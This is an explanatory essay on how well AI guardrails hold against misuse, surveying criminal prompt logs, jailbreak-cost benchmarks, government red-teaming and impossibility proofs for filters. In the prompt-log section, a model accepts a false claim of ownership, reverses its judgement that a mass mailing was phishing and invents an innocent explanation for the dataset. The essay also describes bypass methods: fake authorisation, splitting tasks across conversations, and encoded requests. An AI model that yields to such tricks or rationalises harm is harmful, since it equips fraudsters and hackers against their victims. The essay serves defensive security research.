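# Whether AI Guardrails Can Be Trusted Against Determined Misuse, and How to Design for Their Failure

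## What guardrails are, and what it means to assume they will be bypassed

In artificial intelligence, a guardrail is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help at the moment of use. These models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous collections of text and can then write, explain and program. The two main kinds of guardrail are refusal training and classifiers. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests, outputs or the model's internal signals and block or flag what looks harmful. "Safeguards" is a broader term for everything a developer does against misuse, including guardrails, access rules, monitoring and incident response.

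Models need guardrails because of how developers train them. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, a model absorbs a large fraction of available human knowledge. The second, fine-tuning, is much smaller and shapes how the model behaves. Fine-tuning a model to refuse does not remove what it learned earlier, and attackers try to regain access to those capabilities. For example, a model that refuses to write a fraudulent email is still able to write one, because such an email looks much like honest marketing.

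A bypass is any way of getting help that a guardrail should have stopped, including lying about one's purpose. A jailbreak is one kind of bypass, a prompting technique that makes a model give such help. Researchers call a jailbreak universal if it works on most harmful requests in a domain, though they set different thresholds.

Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from the developer Anthropic, shows how much can depend on these measures. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says the two share the same underlying model. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, explains that without safeguards Fable would be as good at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic had decided in April not to release to the general public.

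### The path of a harmful request

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, so every message passes through equipment the provider controls.

The provider's first source of information about a user is the account, which holds whatever the person supplied at sign-up, perhaps an email address and a payment card, and a record of earlier use. No other stage offers direct evidence of who is asking, and this evidence is usually weak. Rescorla notes that most internet platforms make no real attempt to verify who their users are. Some developers go further with verified access, giving stronger or less restricted models only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

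An input classifier then examines the request. It has only the text, possibly including the earlier conversation, so its only information about the person's purpose is what the person claims. A blunt request for ransomware should be easy to catch. What happens to a flagged request depends on the product. For biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes sending flagged requests to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology, which answers the user instead.

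If the input classifier lets the request through, the model may still refuse it. Training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will. Rescorla gives two reasons why neither training nor filtering can be exact: people can phrase requests in any way they like, which makes compliance with a policy hard to check, and a model may respond differently to the same prompt each time.

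An output classifier examines what the model writes. This gives the developer another chance to catch misuse, because a disguised request can still produce recognisable malware. But the classifier does not have information about how the answer will be used. Code that encrypts files, for example, is a normal part of backup software but can also be used in ransomware.

In later review, automated tools and human staff can search stored conversations across days and accounts, and they may find a pattern in requests that looked harmless individually. The user already has the answer by then, but they can still close the account and improve the classifiers. Anthropic lists much the same measures for Fable 5: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. Engineers call this defence in depth. It puts several safeguards in series so that one failure does not let an attack through,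 but evidence is needed to show whether the layers fail separately.

All of these stages are difficult because of dual use, meaning that the same help serves legitimate and harmful purposes. Security professionals break into systems, with permission, to find weak points before criminals do. Anthropic concedes that this work differs from an attack in who does it and under what authorisation, and a classifier cannot determine either from the text. Biology has the same problem. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

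How well a guardrail resists attack therefore depends partly on how many honest users the developer is willing to turn away. A developer can catch more attacks by accepting more false positives, which are harmless requests or users that the system wrongly blocks or flags. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted.

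How much a bypass matters depends on its uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than with the other tools available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before any other tool could find it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak with the same output would provide no uplift now, because every scanner detects the flaw.

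This discussion covers malicious users and excludes prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or an email and an innocent user's AI assistant follows them while processing the text. Rescorla rightly treats prompt injection separately from misuse by the user, since protecting a user from hidden instructions requires different remedies from stopping a user who wrote the instructions and wants them to work.

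### The habit of assuming failure

Security engineers were planning for their defences to fail long before chatbots existed. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system should remain secure even if the enemy obtained it, so that only the key had to stay secret. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people tend to forget part of the third requirement, that correspondents must be able to change the key at will. Together, the two requirements imply that a defender who expects information to reach the enemy should keep the secret small and easy to replace.

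Guardrails fit this model badly. An attacker can learn a good deal about a classifier by sending it requests and noting which ones get through, so it would be unwise to count on its design staying secret. But a guardrail that classifies text has no key, because nothing in the wording of a request proves that the sender is entitled to an answer. The closest equivalent is a verified account, which a developer can revoke. Retraining a classifier also changes what an attacker has to get past, but Anthropic took several weeks to make the August update to Fable 5's biology classifier.

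*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) discusses the "work factor", the effort needed to get around a mechanism, which a designer should compare with the resources of a likely attacker. The paper's example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. The password is adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, who might need weeks to try them all, but close to useless against someone with a computer that tests a million a second, which would take less than half a second.

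For guardrails the corresponding quantity is attack cost, the money, time and skill needed to get past a safeguard, and it is much harder to calculate. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the work factor is often hard to calculate because attackers may win by searching for an error in the implementation, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take. Jailbreaking is a similar search. Developers can hire testers and time them, but if one succeeds after forty hours, that shows only that forty hours of that tester's work is enough. An easier route may still exist. *effective security* (2010), a short essay on security mechanisms in general, makes the same point that defenders often know the most it could take to break a mechanism but never really know the least, since they may not know all the ways it can fail.

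Two other points in the 1975 paper raise doubts about guardrails. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred mechanisms that deny access by default and list what to permit, because a mistake in one usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a list of what to forbid lets someone in and may go unnoticed. Most guardrails list what to forbid. (Blocking nearly all of biology, as Anthropic did at first, is closer to denial by default, and users noticed its mistakes at once.) The paper also distinguishes protection from preventing accidents, and says that mechanisms that prevent mistakes but that a user can deliberately bypass "have little value in providing protection". Applied strictly, that would dismiss much refusal training. This seems too strict, because it treats "can bypass" as a yes-or-no question, and the work factor gives a reason to ask how much effort the bypass takes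 and who has the resources for it.

Network security has a working rule based on the same attitude, "assume breach". The US National Security Agency (NSA) says in its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) that defenders should protect resources on the assumption that an adversary is already inside. Defenders who follow this rule deny access by default, log everything and watch for suspicious activity, so that an intruder who gets past the outer defenses still cannot go far. The analogy with AI misuse is helpful up to a point, because a network intruder has to keep moving through the defender's systems, while a user who has extracted a dangerous answer can log off and keep it.

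Rescorla's July 2026 draft for policy makers applies this habit to AI. It is bluntest about agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending email or running programs. Rescorla writes that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. The designer should imagine that the model is as malicious as possible, so that the main limit on harm is what the surrounding software lets it do.

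The advice is different for malicious users, because the user is the source of the problem and the harm happens outside the developer's systems. Rescorla considers guardrails on hosted models "modestly effective" and thinks it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, partly because of the arms race over jailbreaks and partly because of open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and alter these models, so users can discard any account requirement, outside classifier or later review. The draft recommends that governments focus on the downstream effects by repairing vulnerable software before attackers exploit it, restricting the materials for chemical weapons, and detecting orders for dangerous biological agents.

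That is a strong claim, but only about sophisticated users. It leaves open how well guardrails work against everyone else. Guardrails still have some use against sophisticated users because, on Rescorla's account, even in the best case those users must supply their own computers and accept results slightly behind the frontier.

### Who the attackers are

Whether a guardrail is good enough depends on the threat model, a description of who the attackers are, what they want, and what skill, money and time they have. A rough scale with four levels of attacker is enough for most purposes.

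The casual user, at the bottom, asks for something harmful out of curiosity or anger and gives up after a refusal or two. The persistent novice, one level up, has little expertise but plenty of time, and will search for other people's jailbreaks and keep trying. Novices are central to the worry about biological weapons because a model might supply the knowledge they lack. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

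Skilled criminals already know their trade. A ransomware gang, for example, wants speed and volume from a model, can tell good output from bad, and will spend money where it expects a return. The most capable attackers are state teams, which the NSA calls "advanced persistent threats", meaning adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, and Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

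The ladder is a simplification that hides Anthropic's distinction between expertise in the harmful field and expertise in manipulating language models. A trained virologist may have no idea how to jailbreak a model, and a hobbyist who jailbreaks models for fun may be unable to tell whether the biology in the output is correct. Jailbreaking techniques can also be shared. An expert may need months to find one, but if that expert publishes it, a novice can copy it the same afternoon. Estimates should therefore separate the effort of discovering a bypass from the effort of using one that somebody else found.

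### Three meanings of trust

People who say they trust a guardrail may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be useless for another. We test all three below.

People who say a guardrail works may mean that it stops everyone. Readers outside the field are likely to understand "safeguard" this way, but the claim is very hard to establish. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative requirement, because proving it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. No number of failed jailbreaks can prove that a guardrail stops everyone, though a single successful one disproves it.

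Or they may mean that beating the guardrail takes more resources than a given attacker will spend. By the definition in *effective security*, a mechanism is effective if an attack takes more resources than success is worth. This kind of trust is always relative to an attacker, so the same classifier can be trustworthy against a casual user but not against a state. The trust can also lapse overnight, when someone publishes a technique or a rival releases a model that gives the same help freely. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use. A developer who relies on this kind of trust in a safety case has to say which attackers the argument covers and why the developer expects them to give up.

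The remaining possibility is that the guardrail holds long enough for someone to catch the attacker. The bypass may well succeed eventually, but the guardrail makes the attempt slow and conspicuous. *Cost of Attack*, a set of notes on computer security, lists time before corrective action and indifference to detection among the things an attacker needs. It describes an outside auditor who broke into a client's network and worked out how to reach its servers, but then set off alarms and ran out of time. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate a related idea, "compromise recording", with an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get the papers only by wrecking the cabinet, so the owner will know they were taken.

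They doubted that it would work well in computers, where a clever intruder can erase the traces. This is less of a problem for hosted models, because the provider keeps the records on its own machines. Finding out must also still help, and that condition is harder to meet. An army that learns the enemy has its plan can make a new one. A developer that finds a dangerous answer in last week's logs can ban the user and perhaps alert the authorities, but the user still has the answer. Detection is therefore most useful against attacks that need many requests over days or months, such as a long intrusion into a company's network, and least useful when one reply supplies the only thing the attacker was missing.

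## How guardrails are bypassed in practice, and at what cost

Evidence about how much effort it takes to bypass guardrails comes from records of real misuse and from deliberate testing. Investigators sometimes recover what criminals typed into AI models. This shows what real offenders tried, but only those careless enough to leave records. Researchers who attack models can compare several under the same conditions, though their skills and methods may differ from a criminal's.

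### What criminals' prompt logs show

In August 2026 Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs from hackers' computers. AI coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex save a log of the user's instructions on the user's own computer, and the hackers had accidentally exposed theirs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Talos describes about ten operations. Some users were writing malware or running frauds, and others were looking for vulnerabilities in other people's systems, with or without permission.

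Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Usually the user claimed to own the target, or to be taking part in a hacking contest or a bug bounty (in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws), and the model complied without proof. Other users split a harmful job into harmless-looking tasks, which works because the guardrail checks each request separately. One group, which broke into organisations mainly in Southeast Asia, divided its campaigns among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the whole plan. Talos found little or no sign that any guardrail had been triggered.

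One log belonged to the operator of a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under a single controller. The operator wanted software for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic from many machines. The cover story was that the software would stress-test protections on the operator's own home network. The model asked some questions about the target, accepted the answers and wrote the software, which the operator seems barely to have understood. The operator then complained that bots were not connecting properly, and it emerged that they were nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to object at this point, after the operator already had a working tool. It kept objecting while the operator insisted that the televisions were virtual machines, meaning simulated computers under the operator's own control.

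The late objections still had some effect. Someone who can't program depends on the model for repairs, and now had to argue for each one. A competent programmer could have fixed the first version without help, so the guardrail mostly hindered users who could do the least with the tool anyway.

A false claim can also lead a model to abandon a correct judgement. Another operator was sending "account update" emails to tens of millions of addresses, many of them in datasets that carried other companies' names. When the legality of this came up, the model said that the recipients might have no account to update and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator replied that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's own website. The model then reversed itself, said that "the ethical question evaporates", and made up an innocent explanation for the dataset names. Talos found public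 complaints from 2009 to 2011 that the same website had harvested its members' address books.

The models did not always comply. One asked a would-be bug hunter for proof of authorisation and warned that testing a company's systems without it breaks US law. Another refused to run an exploit against a live website unless the user produced written permission, and declined to build a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, the same user got help attacking a site by briefly claiming to own it. One password-guessing attack in those logs tried about 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked.

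An attacker who meets a firm refusal may just switch to another model. A Spanish-speaking user spent a long time trying to persuade one model to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The model kept refusing, so the user switched to an "uncensored" model, one without the usual refusals, and it did the work quickly. In at least one case, the resulting agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

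These cases cannot show how often guardrails fail, because Talos does not report how many harmful requests the models refused, or how many people gave up after a refusal and so left no operation to report. The sample also leaves out criminals who protect their logs, and they may well use subtler methods. Some of the cases do not document a bypass at all. For one operation, which collected passwords and source code from 54 systems, Talos recovered the tools and the instruction files but no conversation. For another, which mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, the surviving conversations do not show that AI helped to build the mining tools.

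Cisco also sells security products, so it could profit from the advice Nick Biasini of Talos gave Axios, which was that companies should not trust model guardrails and should build their own protections. The advice is still sensible, and Talos also published the cases in which models refused. Biasini conceded that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to serve people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. The logs are good evidence that a simple lie can be enough to get help with hacking and fraud from several companies' products, but not of how often it is enough. They contain nothing about biological or chemical weapons.

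Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, avoided the problem of self-selected logs by posing as attackers. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), they tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May 2026 and obtained detailed plans for deadly bombings and attacks on the power grid in less than half a day. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, adds that GAO ran four covert tests across two scenarios, that all four chatbots refused at first, and that GAO judged the information viable for planning an attack. Four tests are too few to rank the chatbots, but they suggest that the pattern in the Talos logs extends beyond hacking.

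Organised groups can also spread jailbreaking methods among their members. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* discusses research from Cambridge on Boko Haram, the jihadist group in Nigeria. The researchers found that members had used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and that cells had trained one another in jailbreaking.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

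Testing can supply the missing total of attempted attacks, since the tester knows how many failed. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, did this on a large scale for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. In June and July 2026 they ran the same attacks against four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

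They began with 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from jailbreaks in published papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these into variants, which are complete attacks that can be used with any harmful request. Software assembled 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand. The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and half were simpler requests with obvious malicious intent.

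Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested them in stages. They first tried each variant on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. They called a variant a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

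| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built variants | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

These counts are more likely to be too low than too high. An AI model graded the answers, and an answer counted as a success only if it complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. When the FAR.AI team labelled 600 answers by hand, they found that the model had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. Because a variant needed a 75% success rate to count as a universal jailbreak, a few wrongly counted failures would rarely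 make a poor variant qualify.

About 6% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert chose ingredients that tend to work, without tuning the variants to any particular model. Someone with that experience could expect to break Grok within the first few tries, so $58 is roughly the cost for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software but no judgement about how to use it.

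The headline dollar figures are averages, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The average for Grok in the cyber domain alone was $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). This understates what an attacker would pay for a single jailbreak, because it spreads the spending over 63 of them. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who wants only one, tests candidates one at a time, and stops after confirming on about a hundred requests that one is reliable. The model also allows for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. It gives a price of $206 for Grok in the cyber domain, more than eight times the average. The two methods produced quite different prices but ranked the models in the same order.

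Neither method counts the labour of building the software. According to the announcement, someone could find the ingredients of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching, but the task is harder than that suggests. Companies patch prompts that circulate widely, so FAR.AI usually wrote a new version of the idea behind a public jailbreak. The technical report contradicts the announcement's claim that the $58 attack worked "across every domain we tested". A jailbreak needed to be universal in only one domain to count, and none was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

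The $14,000 figure for Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol is an estimated minimum based on failed attempts, and nobody broke either model at that price. It comes from a standard statistical method called the rule of three. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), so a person searching at random should expect to try at least 330 or so variants before one works. FAR.AI converted this sort of minimum into dollars. A longer search without success would have produced a larger figure, and the figure doesn't measure the cost for someone who searches in a cleverer way.

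The study left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting the prompt based on the model's responses. FAR.AI used only fixed prompts, with at most a scripted follow-up, because an adaptive search against each model would have been too expensive at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The zeros for Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore strong evidence that these models resist new combinations of known tricks, but only weak evidence that they would resist adaptive attacks. FAR.AI's announcement also cautions that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

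Other testing suggests that the difference matters. The Next Web reports that Cisco researchers got past the biological weapons guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Across 15 models from five companies, their attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. Even the lowest rate is above zero, but an attack that works 8% of the time would fall far short of FAR.AI's standard for a universal jailbreak.

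Rohin Shah, the director of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said FAR.AI's results should not be taken as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks vary in severity. This objection has some merit, since Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant but did not directly check whether they were accurate or how much uplift they would give. Earlier research had found that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. Shah's reply is less convincing as an answer to the comparison between models, since the same attacks, used with the same requests, failed against Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol.

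Gemini and Grok did poorly except in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either. Hand-built attacks had produced ten in biology against Grok 4.3 but produced none against its successor, Grok 4.5, which did no better than the older model in the other four domains. A likely reason is that the providers blocked biology requests before the model produced any answer. In FAR.AI's record of harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, Gemini's provider blocked nearly all the biological ones this way and Grok's blocked about four-fifths, but neither blocked any in explosives or cyber. Other safeguards can also work, since OpenAI blocked few of the chemical and explosives requests this way and GPT-5.6 Sol still yielded no universal jailbreak in those domains.

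A company that tests its model only with direct harmful requests will learn little about how well it resists jailbreaks. FAR.AI put each request to each model ten times without a jailbreak. Gemini complied at least once with one of the 180 technical requests and none of the 180 plainly malicious ones, almost matching Fable, which never complied. Grok complied with 15 of the technical requests. The gap between compliance with and without a jailbreak is even wider for some Chinese models. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Kimi complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% with a simple jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) of DeepSeek-V4-Pro found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged.

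### Measuring attacks in hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, partners with leading AI companies to test their safeguards, and it measures how hard they are to break by how long its experts take. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, testers found universal jailbreaks, or attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, in every system they tested. The institute gives no percentage comparable to FAR.AI's 75%, but it found the jailbroken systems' answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

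Some attacks have become much harder. The institute tested two leading models, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to bypass the earlier model's guardrails and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to bypass the later model's.

This is real progress, but the two times measure different kinds of work. The expert found and used an already public weakness against the earlier model, but had to invent a new attack against the later one. The later model's developer had made progress partly by closing the known routes, and that protection lasts only as long as the developer keeps up with new ones.

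Seven hours of expert work is also a small obstacle for some attackers, since a state team or a wealthy criminal gang can easily spare an expert for a day. The institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack, which seems right, though it did not time any novices.

The gaps within a single model are almost as large. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's testing team, described one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies thinks this explains why outsiders get contradictory impressions. A developer that has tested the biology safeguards may truthfully report that a new model is very hard to break, while people on social media post toxic output from it the same afternoon.

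The time needed to bypass guardrails also varies between developers. Among the latest models at the time of the talk, some took the institute's team about 30 minutes and others about five hours. The institute attributes this mainly to how much effort each company had put into its defences. Data from a public attack competition showed hardly any relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Differences in scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097).

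FAR.AI's 2026 results show the same pattern, with large gaps between companies and the strongest defenses in biology. FAR.AI tried a fixed set of attacks and moved on, whereas the institute's experts achieved their perfect record when they could study a particular system and keep inventing attacks until one worked. Davies added that whenever defenders had made progress over the previous two years, the team had come up with more sophisticated attacks, and expected this to continue. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes how automation has since cut the cost of searching for attacks, with methods that include training AI systems to attack other models.

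### When a jailbroken model has no known universal jailbreak

Claims about the same model can conflict because people use "jailbreak" to mean different things. In June 2026, for example, Willison (2026) quoted an article in *The Atlantic* about an apparent bypass of Claude Fable 5's cyber guardrails. The security researcher Katie Moussouris had told the magazine that Fable refused one request about some deliberately insecure code, then complied with a more innocent-sounding request about the same code. The user still had to complete further steps by hand. Moussouris didn't consider this a failure and called it "the model working as intended" for people defending software.

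It is far from a universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's sense, which would have to succeed on three-quarters of the requests in a domain. A tester could correctly report a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic could correctly reply that it knew of no universal one. They could also disagree about whether the same technique is universal. A technique that unlocked nearly everything in one narrow part of biology might count as universal under the institute's broad wording but not under FAR.AI's definition. The institute's finding that every system had a universal jailbreak doesn't settle whether Fable 5 has one, because it covers models up to October 2025, before Fable 5 existed.

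People need more information about a jailbreak than a single word can give. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed in November 2026 to grade jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they apply and how easy they are to use. Grading these separately is helpful because a jailbreak that applies more widely isn't always more dangerous. One that gets a model to recite textbook material on any chemistry topic may be worth less to an attacker than one that works only for the single step the attacker could not solve.

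## Whether any guardrail could stop every attack

The UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, but that doesn't prove the next system must break too. There are three arguments for the stronger claim that no guardrail could ever stop everyone. The first is about computing power, the second is about harmless answers that can be combined to cause harm, and the third is about facts missing from the text of a request. People often cite these arguments together, but they rest on different premises and rule out different things.

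### A filter weaker than its model

Providers run a filter on every message, so it must use little compute and is usually a much smaller model than the one it protects. The larger model may therefore be able to interpret some text that the filter can't. Ball, Gluch and colleagues based a theorem on this gap in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), which they revised as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

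A filter has to let innocent prompts through. According to the theorem, for any large and varied supply of them, someone could build a model and a program whose prompts draw harmful answers from it, and no filter that runs much faster than the model could tell those prompts from the innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle hides a message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing. The best-known design starts with a number r and squares it t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n, so the solution is r^(2^t) mod n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't help. The puzzle's maker knows the two prime numbers that multiply to give n, and can use them to reach the solution in far fewer steps. Nobody has proved that other people lack a shortcut, but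 decades of use in cryptography have not revealed one. (A large quantum computer would provide one, though newer puzzles may resist that too.)

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. Software that generates text normally uses random numbers to help choose each word. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, and the resulting text reads like an innocent prompt. The model recovers the numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that runs for much less time than the model cannot solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot tell these numbers from random ones.

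This proves that such a model exists, but not that every model is like it. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may seem contrived, since they designed it to look for hidden puzzles in its prompts. They respond that an outside body, such as a regulator, might impose a filter without access to the model's internals, and would need one that works on all models. One counterexample is enough to rule out such a filter. But a developer that filters its own model needs the filter to work only on that model, and the theorem does not rule this out. The theorem also does not apply to a filter almost as powerful as the model, because the proof needs a wide gap between them. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), therefore overstates the result.

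Real systems have a milder form of the weakness. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which Jaiden Fairoze and other researchers disguised forbidden requests with a simple code. The filters on several commercial chatbots missed the requests, but the models decoded and answered them. Ball and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a small filter model from Meta, on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. It let through 34% of them as written and between 66% and 88% when encoded, depending on the code. These figures count every prompt that got past the filter, whether or not a useful answer followed. Large providers may also have better filters. Timm and colleagues recommend filters that can interpret common encodings. This would stop attacks that use known codes, but nobody can list every code in advance.

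### Filters that see more than the prompt

An output filter has more information than an input filter because it can examine the answer as well as the request. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters. For any harmless model, they construct a second model and a measure of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does.

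Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that Ball and colleagues' theorem gives the adversary a lot of freedom, because the adversary chooses the measure of harm as well as the model. The model plants a secret message in its output, and the measure counts any output containing such a message as harmful. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem is about outputs whose harm only becomes clear later, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. It does not show that a filter must miss plainly written instructions for a weapon.

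An attacker could ask the model to encode the instructions, though. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) shows that this defeats a filter that sees only outputs. If the model can apply any reversible code and the user may know how to reverse it, any innocent-looking string could be an encoded forbidden one, so a consistent filter would have to block everything or nothing. The result assumes that the model encodes reliably and that the filter can't see the request, which contains the instruction to encode. A provider could refuse to give encoded answers in sensitive fields with little inconvenience to honest users.

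None of these proofs covers a filter that reads the model's internal signals, the numbers it computes while working on an answer. A model that has decoded a request must represent the decoded version somewhere, so a monitor inside the model may catch what an outside filter cannot. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) makes this case against external filters, which have no access to the model's internals. Timm and colleagues say that internal monitors are in many cases harder to bypass than text filters, because they are tied to the model's own computation. They may also need little extra computation, since the model has already done the demanding work of decoding the request. That counts against Ball and colleagues' conclusion, in their revised paper, that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability.

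An internal monitor may be unreliable even if an impossibility proof doesn't apply to it, because it is a trained classifier and can make mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues thought it could be hard to guarantee that such a method would detect forbidden behaviour consistently.

### Harmless answers that add up

Even a filter that judged every message perfectly could miss an attack split across several conversations. Glukhov and colleagues observe that people can usually divide a harmful text or program into parts that are harmless separately. A user who knows how to assemble the parts can request each one in a new conversation, so the filter never sees the whole. Cisco Talos found criminals splitting up their work in much this way.

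Attackers are limited by the need to know how to assemble the parts. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a model that will output letters of the alphabet. In principle it could supply any forbidden text, but only to someone who already knows what the text says. The model helps only by supplying parts the user lacks, so an expert with one gap to fill should benefit more than a novice who doesn't know what to ask.

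Later work weakened this limit by automating the planning. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) had a small model break each multiple-choice question on hazardous biology or chemistry into innocent-looking ones, put them to a larger model behind filters, and combine the answers. The researchers measured leakage as p₁ log(p₁/p₀), where p₀ and p₁ are the small model's confidence in the correct answer before and after the attack. In biology, average leakage with one small model was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard automated jailbreak, and the filters raised fewer flags (0.34 per attack, against 1.15). The attack extracted information without any jailbreak, though making a weapon takes far more than choosing the right answer on a test. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that splitting questions also helped attackers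 in cybersecurity, though less than in biology.

Glukhov and colleagues also worked out how much a guarantee against this would reduce usefulness. If one answer can leak at most ε, then k independent answers can leak up to kε, so limiting the total requires a much tighter limit on each answer. Their simplest method is to answer each question with some probability and otherwise return nothing. If an attacker may ask 100 questions, and the provider will tolerate only as much total leakage as one worst-case answer could cause, the provider can answer just 1% of the time. Honest users asking questions in the restricted area then get 1% of the usefulness. This method is crude, but the paper also proves an upper limit on usefulness for any method that gives the same guarantee.

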